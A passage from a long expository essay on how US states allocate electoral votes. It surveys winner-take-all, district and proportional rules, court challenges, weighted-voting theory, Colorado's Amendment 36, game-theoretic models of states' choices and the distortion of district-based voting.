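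The argument is stronger against rules with many thresholds. Under the whole-number rule, New Mexico's fifth electoral vote in 2000 would have depended on Gore's 366-vote lead there, and Bush would have led nationally by one electoral vote. More than a dozen districts were within one point that year, and Bensen expected more recounts under the district rule. Yet Bush would have won under that rule by 286 to 252 even without carrying Florida statewide, so no single recount could have reversed the outcome. A single recount could have decided an election as close as 1976, when the district rule would have produced a tie that any one district could have broken.

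The third argument is that winner-take-all discourages small parties from splitting the vote by rewarding them less. Nader won no electoral votes in 2000 but would have won 14.9 under the fractional rule and 13 under the whole-number rule. If the Constitution's majority requirement still applied, either total would have kept both Bush and Gore from winning outright. The 5 percent threshold in each state that Representative Eliot Engel proposed in 2001 would eliminate most of these small-party electoral votes.

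Winner-take-all hurts parties with evenly spread support more than it hurts regional parties. Ross Perot won about 19 percent of the vote in 1992 and no electoral votes, while George Wallace won 13.5 percent in 1968 and carried five southern states. The National Archives' *1960 Electoral College Results* lists 15 electoral votes for the segregationist senator Harry Byrd, 14 of them from Alabama and Mississippi. The district recalculation gives only five electoral votes to anyone other than Kennedy and Nixon. A small party can still have influence without winning electoral votes. Nader's 97,488 votes in Florida in 2000 were 180 times Bush's lead there.

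### The vote-dilution lawsuits

In February 2018 voters and advocacy groups asked federal courts to strike down winner-take-all in California, Massachusetts, South Carolina and Texas. They argued that it violated the principle of one person, one vote, because a state counts the losing side's ballots and then discards them before the national total. They also argued that it burdened the First Amendment right of political association. The suits did not challenge each state's number of electoral votes, which the Constitution fixes.

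Their best precedent was *Gray v. Sanders*, a 1963 case about another two-level election. In Georgia's primaries for statewide office, the winner of each county took all of its "unit votes". The Supreme Court struck down this system and observed that it would discard the votes of each county's minority even if counties had unit votes in proportion to their population.

Federal appeals courts rejected all four challenges in 2020. They relied heavily on *Williams v. Virginia State Board of Elections*, in which a lower court had upheld Virginia's winner-take-all law in 1968 and the Supreme Court had affirmed without a full opinion. The judges distinguished Georgia's system because its counties were an intermediate stage in choosing a state official. In a presidential election, a state's voters fill the office of elector, and the statewide count gives every ballot equal weight. On this view,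 voters who back the losing slate have lost an election without having their votes diluted.

The plaintiffs were right that those ballots add nothing to the national total, but the courts measured equality within each state. Under *McPherson v. Blacker*, the state legislature still chooses between winner-take-all and a divided vote.

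## 1999 to 2017: what voting weights groups should have

The 2018 plaintiffs accepted each state's number of electoral votes and challenged winner-take-all. Many theorists instead assume that every group must cast its whole weight for one option, and ask how much weight each group should have.

The European Union prompted much of this work. In its Council of Ministers, each country's single delegate casts all its votes for or against a proposal, so the mathematics is the same as for American states. Every enlargement reopened the question of how many votes each country should get, and common sense had proved a poor guide. As Felsenthal and Machover point out in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers*, Luxembourg had one vote to France's four from 1958 to 1972, but its vote could never change a result.

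### Influence, majorities and welfare

Penrose wanted every citizen to have equal influence. In *Minimizing the mean majority deficit* (1999), Felsenthal and Machover instead aimed to overrule popular majorities as little as possible. The majority deficit of a decision is zero if most voters agree with it, and otherwise it is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. In 2016, it was Clinton's lead over Trump of 2.9 million votes. By this standard, the best weights give the smallest average deficit, so overruling a large majority counts more than overruling a small one.

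Equal influence and majority rule do not guarantee each other. Felsenthal and Machover imagine a country of a million citizens that decides by referendum and gives a random half of them two votes each. Influence is unequal, yet the result will almost always be what the majority wants. If the country instead required unanimity to pass anything, all citizens would have equal influence, but the majority would lose about half the time.

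Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, looked for the weights with the greatest expected social welfare. They described this as a different aim from minimizing the majority deficit, which takes no account of how large a majority is when it gets its way. But if every voter has the same stake, both aims lead to the same weights. Let each voter gain 1 if their candidate wins and lose 1 otherwise, and let M be the popular-vote leader's lead in votes. Welfare is M if the leader wins and −M if there is an inversion. In both cases,

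welfare = M − 2 × majority deficit

The weights have no effect on M, so minimizing the average deficit maximizes average welfare. Felsenthal and Machover had made nearly the same point in a footnote. The two aims differ only when some voters care more than others. Barberà and Jackson would then give more weight to the groups whose voters care more.

### Population times the average margin

Suppose state i has n_i voters and A leads B there by a margin t_i. If A wins, the state's voters together gain n_i t_i, which is negative if most of them preferred B. If every margin were known, the best choice would be A when the sum of n_i t_i over all the states is positive and B when it is negative, which is the same result as the national popular vote.

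Under winner-take-all, the second level of the election has only the name of each state's winner to go on. The best available method is to estimate n_i t_i from that name. If the candidates are evenly matched beforehand, the estimate is n_i times the average of |t_i|, with a plus sign if A carried the state and a minus sign if B did. Adding up these estimates and electing the leader is the same as a weighted vote with

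w_i = n_i × (average of |t_i|)

A state's weight should be proportional to its winner's expected lead in ballots. For example, a country that always split 62 to 38 would get a weight equal to 24 percent of its population.

The derivation requires the groups to be independent of one another. Otherwise one state's result would provide information about the margins in other states, and as Barberà and Jackson note, the best rule would be more complicated than a fixed set of weights.

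Their first example has five voters who each decide by coin toss. Two countries have one voter each and a third has three. The winning side in the large country leads by three votes a quarter of the time and by one vote otherwise, an average of 1.5. The best weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries then make a majority, so this amounts to one vote per country. Weights proportional to population would let the large country decide every vote alone.

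| Rule | Inversions among the 32 possible votes | Average majority deficit | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, 1, 3 | 6 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| Weights 1, 1, 1.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| One count of all five voters | 0 | 0 | 1.875 |

The answer changes if the three voters in the large country always agree. The average lead there is then three votes, and that country should decide alone. Average welfare would be 3, compared with 2.5 if each country had one vote.

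The best weights depend on how the average margin changes with population. If voters decide independently, the winner of a state with n voters leads by √(2n/π) votes on average, so weights should be proportional to the square root of population. Felsenthal and Machover call this the second square-root rule, because Penrose's original rule concerned each group's power and this one concerns its weight. With many groups, the two rules differ little. In Felsenthal and Machover's calculations for a 28-member EU, square-root weights brought every country's power within 3.3 percent of the share needed for equal influence.

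To allow for voters who think alike, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members. Everyone in a block has the same opinion, and the blocks are independent of each other. If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger country has more of them, their votes partly cancel out, and the best weight grows roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, the average percentage margin is the same everywhere, and weights should be proportional to population. The EU's Nice Treaty of 2000 had weights close to the square-root pattern, and the EU constitution drafted in 2003 had proportional ones.

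The formula gives proportional weights whenever large groups have, on average, the same percentage margins as small ones. Felsenthal and Machover consider proportional weights a mistake based on a false analogy with proportional representation. They argue that a delegate never speaks for a unanimous country, but the formula doesn't require unanimity.

Equalizing voters' influence usually requires the same weights, proportional to population times the average margin. One ballot's chance of deciding a state is proportional to how common near-ties are there, divided by n_i. If the states' margins have distributions of similar shape, near-ties become proportionally rarer as the typical margin widens. The weights therefore depend much more on what one assumes about voters than on which of these aims one chooses.

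### California and Wyoming

The 2020 census counted 39.5 million people in California and 577,000 in Wyoming. California has 68.5 times as many people as Wyoming but 18 times as many electoral votes.

| Assumption about voters | California's best weight relative to Wyoming's |
|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 8.3 |
| Average margins shrink slightly with size, as in 1960–2000 | about 35 |
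| Average margins are the same in all states | 68.5 |

Relative to Wyoming, California has more than twice the weight it should if voters are independent, and about a quarter of the weight it should if states have equal average margins. The middle row uses the exponent of −0.16 that Gelman and colleagues fitted to state margins, which makes the best weight proportional to population to the power 0.84. This is the most realistic of the three assumptions, and it implies that California has about half the weight it should.

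Apart from the two electoral votes each state gets for its senators, the Electoral College allocates votes roughly in proportion to population, so it is not a compromise between the square-root and proportional rules. California has 1.36 times the population of Texas and 1.35 times its electoral votes, which is almost exactly proportional; the square-root rule would give it 1.16 times as many. Wyoming's excess comes mostly from its two Senate-based votes. Without those votes in every state, California would have 52 times Wyoming's weight.

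A rough calculation for the 50 states and Washington, DC, shows how much the weights matter overall. It uses House seats in place of population and the same normal approximation as the earlier argument about inversion rates. The losses are relative to the best possible weights under winner-take-all.

| Weights | Welfare lost if voters are independent | Welfare lost if average margins are equal |
|---|---|---|
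| Square root of population | none | 8 to 9 percent |
| Proportional to population | about 8 percent | none |
| Actual electoral votes | about 5 percent | under 1 percent |

Under the fitted exponent, the loss from the actual electoral votes is also well under 1 percent. Wyoming has far too many electoral votes relative to California, but the smallest states together have so few that this has little effect on the national result.

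Winner-take-all itself lowers welfare much more. Even with the best weights, average welfare is about 20 percent lower than under a national popular vote if voters decide independently, and about 13 percent lower under the uniform margin model. All these figures assume independent states and evenly matched candidates, so they indicate only relative size. They fit Strömberg's finding that proportional weights would hardly have changed the inversion rate.

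### Unequal benefits

Weights that maximize total welfare can distribute it very unevenly. Barberà and Jackson show this by enlarging the third country in their example while the other two keep one voter each. When the third country has five voters, its best weight is 1.875, so any two countries still make a majority. The expected payoff is then 0.5 for a voter in a small country and 0.19 for a voter in the large one. With seven voters, the large country's weight rises to 2.19, more than the other two combined, so it decides alone. The expected payoff becomes 0 for a voter in a small country and 0.31 for a voter in the large one.

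When there are many large groups, such jumps disappear. If voters are independent, square-root weights give everyone roughly the same expected payoff. If average margins are equal, proportional weights favor large groups. Californians would then be on the winning side more often than people in Wyoming, even though each ballot had about the same chance of being decisive, because a voter's success would depend mostly on having many like-minded neighbors, and a Californian's neighbors would together have more voting weight.

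### Choosing a policy on a scale

Councils often choose a level, such as a tax rate, rather than one of two options. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) asked which weights would give voters equal influence over such decisions. In their model, each voter has a favorite point on a scale and likes policies less the further they lie from it on either side. Each delegate takes the position of their group's median voter. The council then adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions, because no other policy can beat it in a pairwise vote.

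In the model, large groups have an advantage that they lack in a choice between two options. The median of many independent voters varies little, so a large group's delegate is usually near the center, where the decision falls, while delegates from small groups are more often outliers. With many groups, a delegate's chance of being decisive is proportional to the group's weight times the probability density of the delegate's position at the center. For independent voters with the same distribution of opinion, that density grows with the square root of the number of voters in the group.

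An individual voter has a 1/n chance of being the group's median. Influence is therefore proportional to

w × √n × 1/n = w/√n

and it is equal for everyone when w is proportional to √n. Penrose's rule thus survives the move to a scale, though the reason for it is different.

The square-root rule fails when voters within a group tend to shift their opinions together, because a large group's delegate is then no longer reliably near the center of opinion. Once these shared shifts dominate, delegates' positions vary equally whatever the size of their groups, and equal influence requires weights proportional to population.

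Very small shared shifts in opinion are enough to make the weights almost proportional to population. If both the shifts and the differences between individuals are normally distributed, the square-root ratio of 8.3 between California's and Wyoming's weights applies only when there are no shared shifts. When the standard deviation of the shifts is one thousandth of that of opinion within a state, the ratio is already 36. At one hundredth, it is 68.

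Kurz and colleagues argue that this model is relevant to the presidency even though electors normally choose between two candidates, because those two emerged from a much larger field and partly choose their platforms with the election in mind.

### Moving voters between districts

Good weights can make inversions rarer or smaller, but the result still depends on the district borders. Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, give an example with five voters in three districts, where three voters support A and two support B. If A's three supporters share a district and B's two supporters have one each, B wins by two districts to one. If one A supporter and one B supporter have a district each, and the other two A supporters share the third with the other B supporter, A wins by two to one.

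Bervoets and Merlin asked which two-level rules give the same winner no matter how voters are divided into districts. They required that when all voters in a district want the same candidate, the district elects that candidate. With two candidates, only two kinds of rule qualify. Under the first, the same candidate wins whatever the votes. Under the second, one of the two outcomes occurs only if every voter backs a particular candidate, so a single dissenter reverses it.

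Most of the proof is the following argument. Suppose A and B each have many supporters, and like-minded voters are grouped so that every district is unanimous. Depending on the grouping, A can carry any number of districts from one to all but one. Since the grouping must not matter, all these patterns must elect the same candidate, say B. Now suppose everyone supports A except one voter, who is alone in a district. A carries every district but one, so B wins. A can therefore win, if at all, only when the voters are unanimous.

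Weakening the unanimity condition doesn't help much. If a district has to follow its voters' wishes only when it has a single voter, the additional rules depend on whether a candidate's number of votes is odd or even, so any voter who switches sides changes the winner.

The proof assumes that districts can be any size, including a single voter, and that the second level ignores district size. Neither assumption holds for real states. But Chambers (2007), in *Consistent representative democracy*, weighted each district's winner by the number of voters there, and the acceptable rules were hardly better. A rule that treats all voters alike and respects unanimity can be independent of the districts only if it lets each voter veto certain options. So weights proportional to population can't make winner-take-all independent of state borders.

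Voters can exploit this dependence without anyone redrawing a map. In 2000, supporters of Ralph Nader proposed swapping votes across state lines. A Nader supporter in a close state would vote for Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Each candidate's national total would stay the same, but Gore might gain a state. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects such arrangements.

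Avoiding these results requires districts to report more than the name of a winner. In *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (2005), Chambers shows that proportional representation is independent of the districts because its outcome is the makeup of a governing body, which differs for each division of the vote. He also constructs rules that are independent of the districts and come as close as desired to majority rule within each one. Their outcomes can be lotteries between the two options, so a candidate who lost the popular vote could become president by chance. The alternative is the proportional rule with weights equal to the number of ballots cast, which amounts to a national popular vote.

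## 2003 to 2023: why states keep a rule that leaves them all worse off

A state can stop wasting its minority's votes by adopting the proportional rule on its own. In November 2004 Colorado's voters rejected Amendment 36, which would have divided the state's nine electoral votes by each ticket's share of the ballots, rounded to the nearest whole number. Any electoral votes left over would have gone to the leading ticket. The change would have applied to the presidential election held the same day.

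Opponents said Colorado would lose influence. In a close race, the state's winner would have a net gain of one electoral vote (five to four) instead of nine. According to FindLaw, critics saw this as "unilateral disarmament" unless every other state did the same. Party interest also mattered, because George W. Bush was the favorite in Colorado and the measure would probably have given John Kerry four electoral votes. Roll Call's *Colorado's Electoral Fix Could Bolster House, Not American Voters* (2004) reported that the state's Republican leaders strongly opposed it. In WORLD's *Electoral challenge*, a Republican spokesman pointed out that the measure's backers had not tried anything similar in California.

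The Colorado Secretary of State's *Ballot Questions* lists 696,770 votes for the amendment and 1,306,834 against, or 34.8 percent in favor. Party loyalty can't fully explain the defeat. Kerry won about a million votes in Colorado, so at least 300,000 of his supporters did not vote for a measure that would have helped him.

The 2000 election shows what they might have been giving up. Bush won Colorado by eight points, but under the amendment's formula Al Gore would have received three of the eight electoral votes the state then had. Those three votes would have brought Gore to 270, counting a Washington, DC, elector who abstained in protest, and made him president.

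Beisbart and Bovens (2008), in *A power measure analysis of Amendment 36 in Colorado*, compared the existing system with a switch to the proportional rule by Colorado alone and a switch by every state. The switch by Colorado alone was worse on every measure of voting power, both for Coloradans and for the country. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a similar result from 2011 by Patrick Hummel, who showed that when one state abandons winner-take-all for the proportional rule, a majority of its voters end up worse off.

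A switch by every state would help Colorado but hurt the country if voting power is calculated from the rules alone. If voting power is estimated from how people actually vote, the switch would help the country but, with some qualifications, hurt Colorado.

Rounding to whole electors may explain the first pair of results. If everyone votes by coin toss, large states split almost exactly evenly. A state with an even number of electoral votes would then give neither candidate a lead, and a state with an odd number would give its winner a lead of one elector, so Colorado, with nine votes, would matter as much as California, with 55.

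### Voting blocs

Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* had already described the conflict between one group's interest and everyone's in 2003. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. Banzhaf had shown that voting as a bloc gives its members more power. Gelman showed that it also lowers average power in the electorate, which makes cooperating within a bloc selfish.

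In Gelman's simple model, a bloc gives its members the most voting power when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 people in an electorate of a million. If everyone votes by coin toss, forming such a bloc multiplies each member's power by about 22. Because the bloc usually outweighs the lead among the other voters, their power falls by about 62 percent. Average power across all voters falls by nearly 60 percent.

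States don't choose their size, but they do choose whether to vote as a bloc.

### The game between states

Kikuchi and Koriyama modeled this choice as a game between states and proved that it is a prisoner's dilemma under very general conditions. Before anyone knows how people will vote, each state chooses a rule f_i that converts its margin t_i into a division of its electoral votes. A state may choose any rule that never gives a candidate fewer electoral votes for a better margin. Everyone then votes for their preferred candidate.

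A voter gets 1 if that candidate wins and −1 otherwise. In a state that A carries by 60 to 40, the average voter therefore gets 0.2 if A becomes president and −0.2 if B does. Let D be +1 when A wins nationally and −1 when B wins. A state's payoff is then

payoff of state i = average of t_i × D

taken over all the ways the election could turn out. A payoff of zero means that a voter in the state is on the winning side half the time, and a payoff of 0.25 means 62.5 percent of the time.

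The main theorem assumes that the margins vary continuously and that every combination of them is possible, however unlikely. This still allows states to lean heavily toward one party and their results to be correlated. The theorem also assumes that no state has more than half of the total weight; California, the largest, has 10 percent.

### Why winner-take-all is each state's best choice

Take one state, and let the other states use any rules they like.

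1. Suppose A carries the state. Its average voter gains if A becomes president and loses if B does, so the state does best by making A's victory as likely as possible.
2. The state adds w_i × x to A's electoral lead, where x is a number from −1 to +1 set by its rule. A larger x can turn a national defeat for A into a victory but never the reverse. No choice is better than x = 1.
3. If B carries the state, the same reasoning gives x = −1. The rule that chooses +1 for every lead and −1 for every deficit is winner-take-all.
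4. Winner-take-all is also sometimes strictly better. Suppose all the other states use the proportional rule. A's lead from those states can then be any number up to their total weight in either direction. Suppose A carries the state but its rule gives some x below 1. There is some chance that A's lead elsewhere falls between −w_i and −w_i × x, where the state's full weight would elect A and the smaller amount would not.

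Winner-take-all is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than another rule and sometimes better. Colorado in 2000 illustrates the fourth step. The other states gave Gore a lead of four electoral votes, again counting the abstaining elector for him. Colorado gave all eight of its votes to Bush, which overcame that lead. A five-to-three split would have left Gore ahead by two.

Jefferson reached the same conclusion about Virginia in 1800, when most other states already voted as blocs. The proof shows that the conclusion holds whatever the other states do, so one state's promise to divide its votes gives the rest no reason to follow.

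### Why every state could do better

An arrangement is efficient if no other arrangement Pareto dominates it. The second half of the theorem identifies all the efficient arrangements and shows that winner-take-all is not among them.

1. Give each state a number q_i, zero or positive, for how much its payoff counts. At least one must be positive. The weighted total of the payoffs is the average of D × (q_1 t_1 + q_2 t_2 + … + q_n t_n).
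2. This total is highest if A wins whenever the sum in brackets is positive and B wins whenever it is negative. Any procedure that picks a different winner with some positive probability has a lower total. Electing the candidate with the positive sum is therefore efficient, because an arrangement that helped one state without hurting another would have at least as high a total.
3. Conversely, every efficient arrangement maximizes such a total for some choice of the numbers q_i. (Kikuchi and Koriyama get this from a standard theorem, after also letting the states draw lots between arrangements.)
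4. Suppose winner-take-all were efficient. Since no state decides the election alone, at least two states would need a positive q. Let the remaining states be almost tied. If A wins the first of the two in a landslide and barely loses the second, the sum is positive and A should win. If A barely wins the first and loses the second in a landslide, the sum is negative and B should win. Each candidate has carried the same states both times, so winner-take-all elects the same person both times and must be wrong once.

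Some other arrangement therefore makes at least one state better off and none worse off. If one state had more than half the weight, the proof would fail at the fourth step, because that state would decide every election and no change could help another state without hurting the dominant state.

A landslide matters more to a state's average voter than a near-tie does, so an efficient procedure must account for the size of each state's margin. Closely divided states would therefore have to give up casting all their electoral votes for one candidate, even though a state that prefers A by 51 to 49 does best by giving A all of its votes. If a formula relied on states to report their margins, that state would report 100 to 0, which would have the same effect as winner-take-all.

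Kikuchi and Koriyama proved that, among all procedures for choosing between two candidates, the only efficient ones that give no state a reason to misreport its margin let a single state decide the outcome. In practice, the difficulty arises because each state chooses its own rule. Vote counts are public, so a rule imposed on all states at once could use the true margins.

### Florida, New York and Wyoming

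The theorem does not show which arrangement would help every state, and the obvious choices can fail to do so. Kikuchi and Koriyama illustrate this under the uniform margin model with an imaginary country of Florida, New York and Wyoming.

| State | Electoral votes | Voting-age population | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Popular vote | Margins counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 29 | 15,047,000 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.343 | 0.271 |
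| New York | 29 | 13,684,000 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.271 |
| Wyoming | 3 | 422,000 | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Average per person | | | 0.250 | 0.328 | 0.329 | 0.271 |

Under winner-take-all, any two of the three states make a majority, so Wyoming's three votes are worth as much as Florida's 29. Each state is on the winning side three times in four and the losing side once. The average size of a margin is 0.5, so each state's payoff is 0.5 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 0.25.

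Under the proportional rule, Wyoming can add at most three electoral votes to a candidate's lead, which affects the outcome only when Florida and New York almost cancel each other out. A Wyoming voter is on the winning side 51.7 percent of the time under this rule, compared with 62.5 percent under winner-take-all. A popular vote is even worse for Wyoming because the state also loses the extra weight that small states get in the Electoral College. Both changes help the two large states a great deal and raise the average payoff per person, but they do not benefit every state.

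In the last column, the winner is the candidate with the larger sum of the three states' percentage margins, regardless of state size. All three payoffs rise to 0.271. The two procedures disagree only when one state votes against the other two by a margin larger than theirs combined, which was the definition of an inversion with three equal states. This happens in one election out of eight, and the whole gain comes from changing the winner in those elections.

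This arrangement would be unattractive in a real country because a ten-point win in Wyoming would cancel a ten-point win in Florida, which has about 36 times as many adults. Its average payoff per person is also well below that of the proportional rule. A reform can therefore make every state better off without being the best or fairest option.

### Fifty-one jurisdictions

Wyoming's strength under winner-take-all depends on there being only three states. With many states, a small state no longer has as much power as a large one, and the proportional rule starts to benefit every state. Kikuchi and Koriyama used the uniform margin model to simulate ten billion elections in the 50 states and Washington, DC, with the electoral votes used in 2020.

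| Electoral votes | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Winner-take-all payoff as a share of proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Wyoming and seven others) | 0.0113 | 0.0133 | 85.2% |
| 10 | 0.0378 | 0.0443 | 85.3% |
| 29 (Florida, New York) | 0.1120 | 0.1303 | 85.9% |
| 38 (Texas) | 0.1494 | 0.1729 | 86.4% |
| 55 (California) | 0.2356 | 0.2614 | 90.1% |

Every jurisdiction does better under the proportional rule, though the gains are small in absolute terms. A Californian would be on the winning side 63.1 percent of the time instead of 61.8, and a Wyoming voter 50.7 percent instead of 50.6.

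The ratios are close to 0.866, the value they approach as the number of states grows. When A carries a state by t, the state adds w_i × f(t) to A's lead. This affects the outcome only if the lead from all the other states is smaller than that. If that lead is roughly normal with standard deviation s, the probability is about 2 × w_i × f(t) / (s√(2π)). Multiplying by t and averaging gives

payoff of state i ≈ 2 × w_i × (average of t × f(t)) / (s√(2π))

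With uniform margins, the average of t × f(t) is 1/2 under winner-take-all and 1/3 under the proportional rule. But when the other states also divide their votes, their combined lead shrinks by a factor of √3. If every state changes together, the comparison is therefore 1/2 against √3/3 (about 0.577), a ratio of 0.866. This ratio is the correlation between a margin and its sign, which also determines how often inversions happen.

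California gains less from the change than other states do because it is so large. The other states' combined lead is usually small under the proportional rule, so a Californian landslide is often bigger than needed to decide the election.

The same formula gives a small state's payoffs in the dilemma. In this table, 100 is the state's payoff when every state uses winner-take-all.

| The state's own rule | All others use winner-take-all | All others use the proportional rule |
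|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 100 | 173 |
| Proportional | 67 | 115 |

A state that is alone in dividing its electoral votes loses a third of its payoff. If all states divided theirs, each would gain 15 percent, but any one of them could then gain another 50 percent by returning to winner-take-all. National Popular Vote argues similarly that each state that adopts the district rule adds to the influence of those that keep winner-take-all. Kikuchi and Koriyama conclude that states need a way to commit jointly, such as the National Popular Vote compact.

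They also simulated a version of the district rule in which each state gives two electoral votes to its statewide winner and divides the rest in proportion to the vote. Every state does better than under winner-take-all, by 48 percent in Wyoming and 6 percent in California. States with up to 16 electoral votes prefer this to the proportional rule. Small states keep more of the advantage of voting as a bloc because the two winner-take-all votes are a much larger share of their electoral votes.

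The simulated rule, which no state uses, allocates electoral votes proportionally and gives the statewide winner a two-vote bonus. This finding therefore does not support extending the rule used in Maine and Nebraska, where each district is a winner-take-all contest.

### States with close elections

The dilemma holds for almost any pattern of voting. The finding that the proportional rule benefits every state requires much stronger assumptions: that states vote independently, that neither candidate has an advantage beforehand, and that margins are equally spread out in every state.

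The last condition matters a great deal. If a small state's margins are typically k times as wide as those elsewhere, its average |t| scales with k, but its average t² scales with k². By the formula above, a switch by every state to the proportional rule then multiplies the small state's payoff by 1.155 × k, so the state loses if k is below 0.866. A state with margins half as wide as the others' would lose 42 percent of its payoff.

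Swing states can therefore have good reason to oppose the proportional rule even if every state adopts it. Winner-take-all turns a narrow margin in a swing state into a full bloc of electoral votes, while the proportional rule would turn it into only a small lead. This may be why Beisbart and Bovens found, using actual voting patterns, that Colorado would lose from a general switch. The theorem still guarantees that some arrangement would benefit every state, but that arrangement might have to give extra weight to margins in swing states, which would be hard to defend to voters elsewhere.

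Winner-take-all harms the states less when their votes are more correlated. If national swings moved all the states together and they differed little otherwise, the same candidate would win under nearly every rule. Each state would still have a reason to choose winner-take-all, but the states would be hardly any worse off if they all did.

### Parties and third candidates

In the model, each state chooses the rule that best serves its average voter. In practice, legislatures choose the rule, and parties control legislatures. A party that always wants B to win will favor winner-take-all if it expects B to carry the state, and dividing the votes if it expects A to. The first case is more common, because the party that controls a state's legislature usually wins its presidential vote too. Party interest alone would therefore keep winner-take-all in most states.

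The two explanations lead to different predictions where one party controls the state and the other usually wins its presidential vote. Republicans governed six states that Barack Obama carried in 2012. They had a clear party motive to divide those states' electoral votes, but none of the six did so. Either concern for the state's influence or caution about future elections could explain this. Donald Trump carried five of the six in 2016, and dividing their votes would have cost him many electoral votes. Colorado's 300,000 or more reluctant Kerry supporters are better evidence that something besides party advantage matters, although some may have objected to changing the rules for an election already under way.

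Maine and Nebraska are harder to explain with the model, because both could increase their weight by returning to winner-take-all. One reason Nebraska hasn't, which the model doesn't include, is that the district rule brings campaign visits and spending to Omaha.

The model also has only two candidates, so nobody has a reason to vote for anyone but their favorite. With three or more, the allocation rule can change how people vote. Under Amendment 36, a third ticket could have won an elector in Colorado with about 5.6 percent of the ballots, so its supporters would have had less reason to switch to a major candidate. Kikuchi and Koriyama leave open whether winner-take-all is still a state's best choice when there are more than two candidates.

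### When voters can stay home

Everyone votes in the model, whichever rule the states choose. Hizen and colleagues, including Kikuchi and Koriyama, tested what happens when people can abstain, using a 2021 online experiment with 168 students at Osaka University. Three groups of voters chose between two candidates, and each group's weight equaled its population. The students made up one group, and computers played the other two according to the theory's predictions.

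Each student faced 18 elections under winner-take-all and the same 18 under the proportional rule. Students earned 1,000 points if their candidate won, and voting cost a random number of points, up to 200. Before learning the cost, students stated the most they would pay to vote.

Students in the smaller camp voted at lower rates than those in the larger camp, although in theory they should often vote at higher rates because each of their ballots matters more. In one election, each member of the students' group had only a 10 percent chance of favoring candidate A, while the other two groups leaned toward A enough to make support even overall. The table shows turnout in the students' group.

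| Supporters of | Rule | Predicted turnout | Actual turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (minority in the group) | Winner-take-all | 28% | 7% |
| A (minority in the group) | Proportional | 75% | 10% |
| B (majority in the group) | Winner-take-all | 14% | 29% |
| B (majority in the group) | Proportional | 25% | 46% |

The pattern was most consistent among minorities. In 13 elections, one candidate had more support, either in the students' group or overall. The minority's turnout was significantly below the prediction in 10 of these elections under winner-take-all and in 11 under the proportional rule. The majority's turnout was significantly above the prediction in four under winner-take-all and in six under the proportional rule.

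These choices made welfare more unequal. When one candidate led both in the students' group and overall, the minority's expected payoff under winner-take-all was 23 percent below the prediction, and the majority's was 14 percent above it. Under the proportional rule, the minority's was 38 percent below and the majority's was 25 percent above. When the candidates were evenly matched, payoffs were very close to the predictions.

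The experiment doesn't overturn the case for the proportional rule. In the three elections where 90 percent of the students' group was expected to favor one candidate and support was even overall, the reported figures imply an average payoff per group member of 0.66 under the proportional rule and 0.47 under winner-take-all, with a win worth 1. The predicted payoffs were closer, at 0.53 and 0.45. But the extra gain went to a one-sided group whose majority turned out at high rates, and it came partly by lowering the payoffs of two groups that leaned the other way, whose computerized voters could not raise their turnout in response.

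## 2006 to 2023: how much welfare a district-based election can lose

In the game between states, every voter gains the same amount when their candidate wins. Real voters care by different amounts, but a ballot counts the same whether the voter barely prefers A or dreads B, so even a simple majority vote can elect the candidate who does less good overall. Since 2006, computer scientists have studied how large this loss of welfare can be, and since 2019, how much districts can add to it.

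### Values and votes

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure what a group loses when its members vote instead of reporting exactly how much they value each option. They had software agents in mind. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of Mars rovers choosing among a million joint plans. A rover would need about 20 million bits to send a value for every plan, but only 20 bits to name its favorite.

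Suppose each voter has a value of zero or more for each candidate, and each voter's values add up to 1. A candidate's social welfare is the sum of all voters' values for that candidate. The distortion of a voting rule is then the largest possible value of

(welfare of the best candidate) / (welfare of the elected candidate)

over all the values that voters might have. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always elects the best candidate. A distortion of 3 means that the winner always provides at least a third of the welfare that the best candidate would.

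Making the values add up to 1 gives every voter the same total to spread over the candidates. Without some such assumption, one voter could care more than everyone else combined, and votes would not reveal it. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that no deterministic rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, then has a finite distortion. (Another line of research uses distances between voters and candidates instead of values.)

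For a single plurality vote among m candidates, Caragiannis and Procaccia show that the distortion is at most m². The winner gets at least 1/m of the n votes. Each of those voters values the winner at 1/m or more, because a voter's favorite can't be worth less than the average candidate. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m², and no candidate's can exceed n. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), no deterministic rule based on rankings improves on this by more than a constant factor.

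### Seven voters in three districts

Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, extended the measure to two-level elections, citing the inversions of 2000 and 2016 as motivation. In distributed voting, each district gives its whole weight to its own winner, and the candidate with the most weight wins overall. A "district" is any first-level group, so a state counts as one.

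Their example has seven voters and three candidates. Each district's weight equals its number of voters.

| Voter | District | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

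A is the best candidate by a wide margin, but only two voters rank A first. Three rank B first, so B wins a single plurality vote, which gives a ratio of 3.9/1.7, or 2.29.

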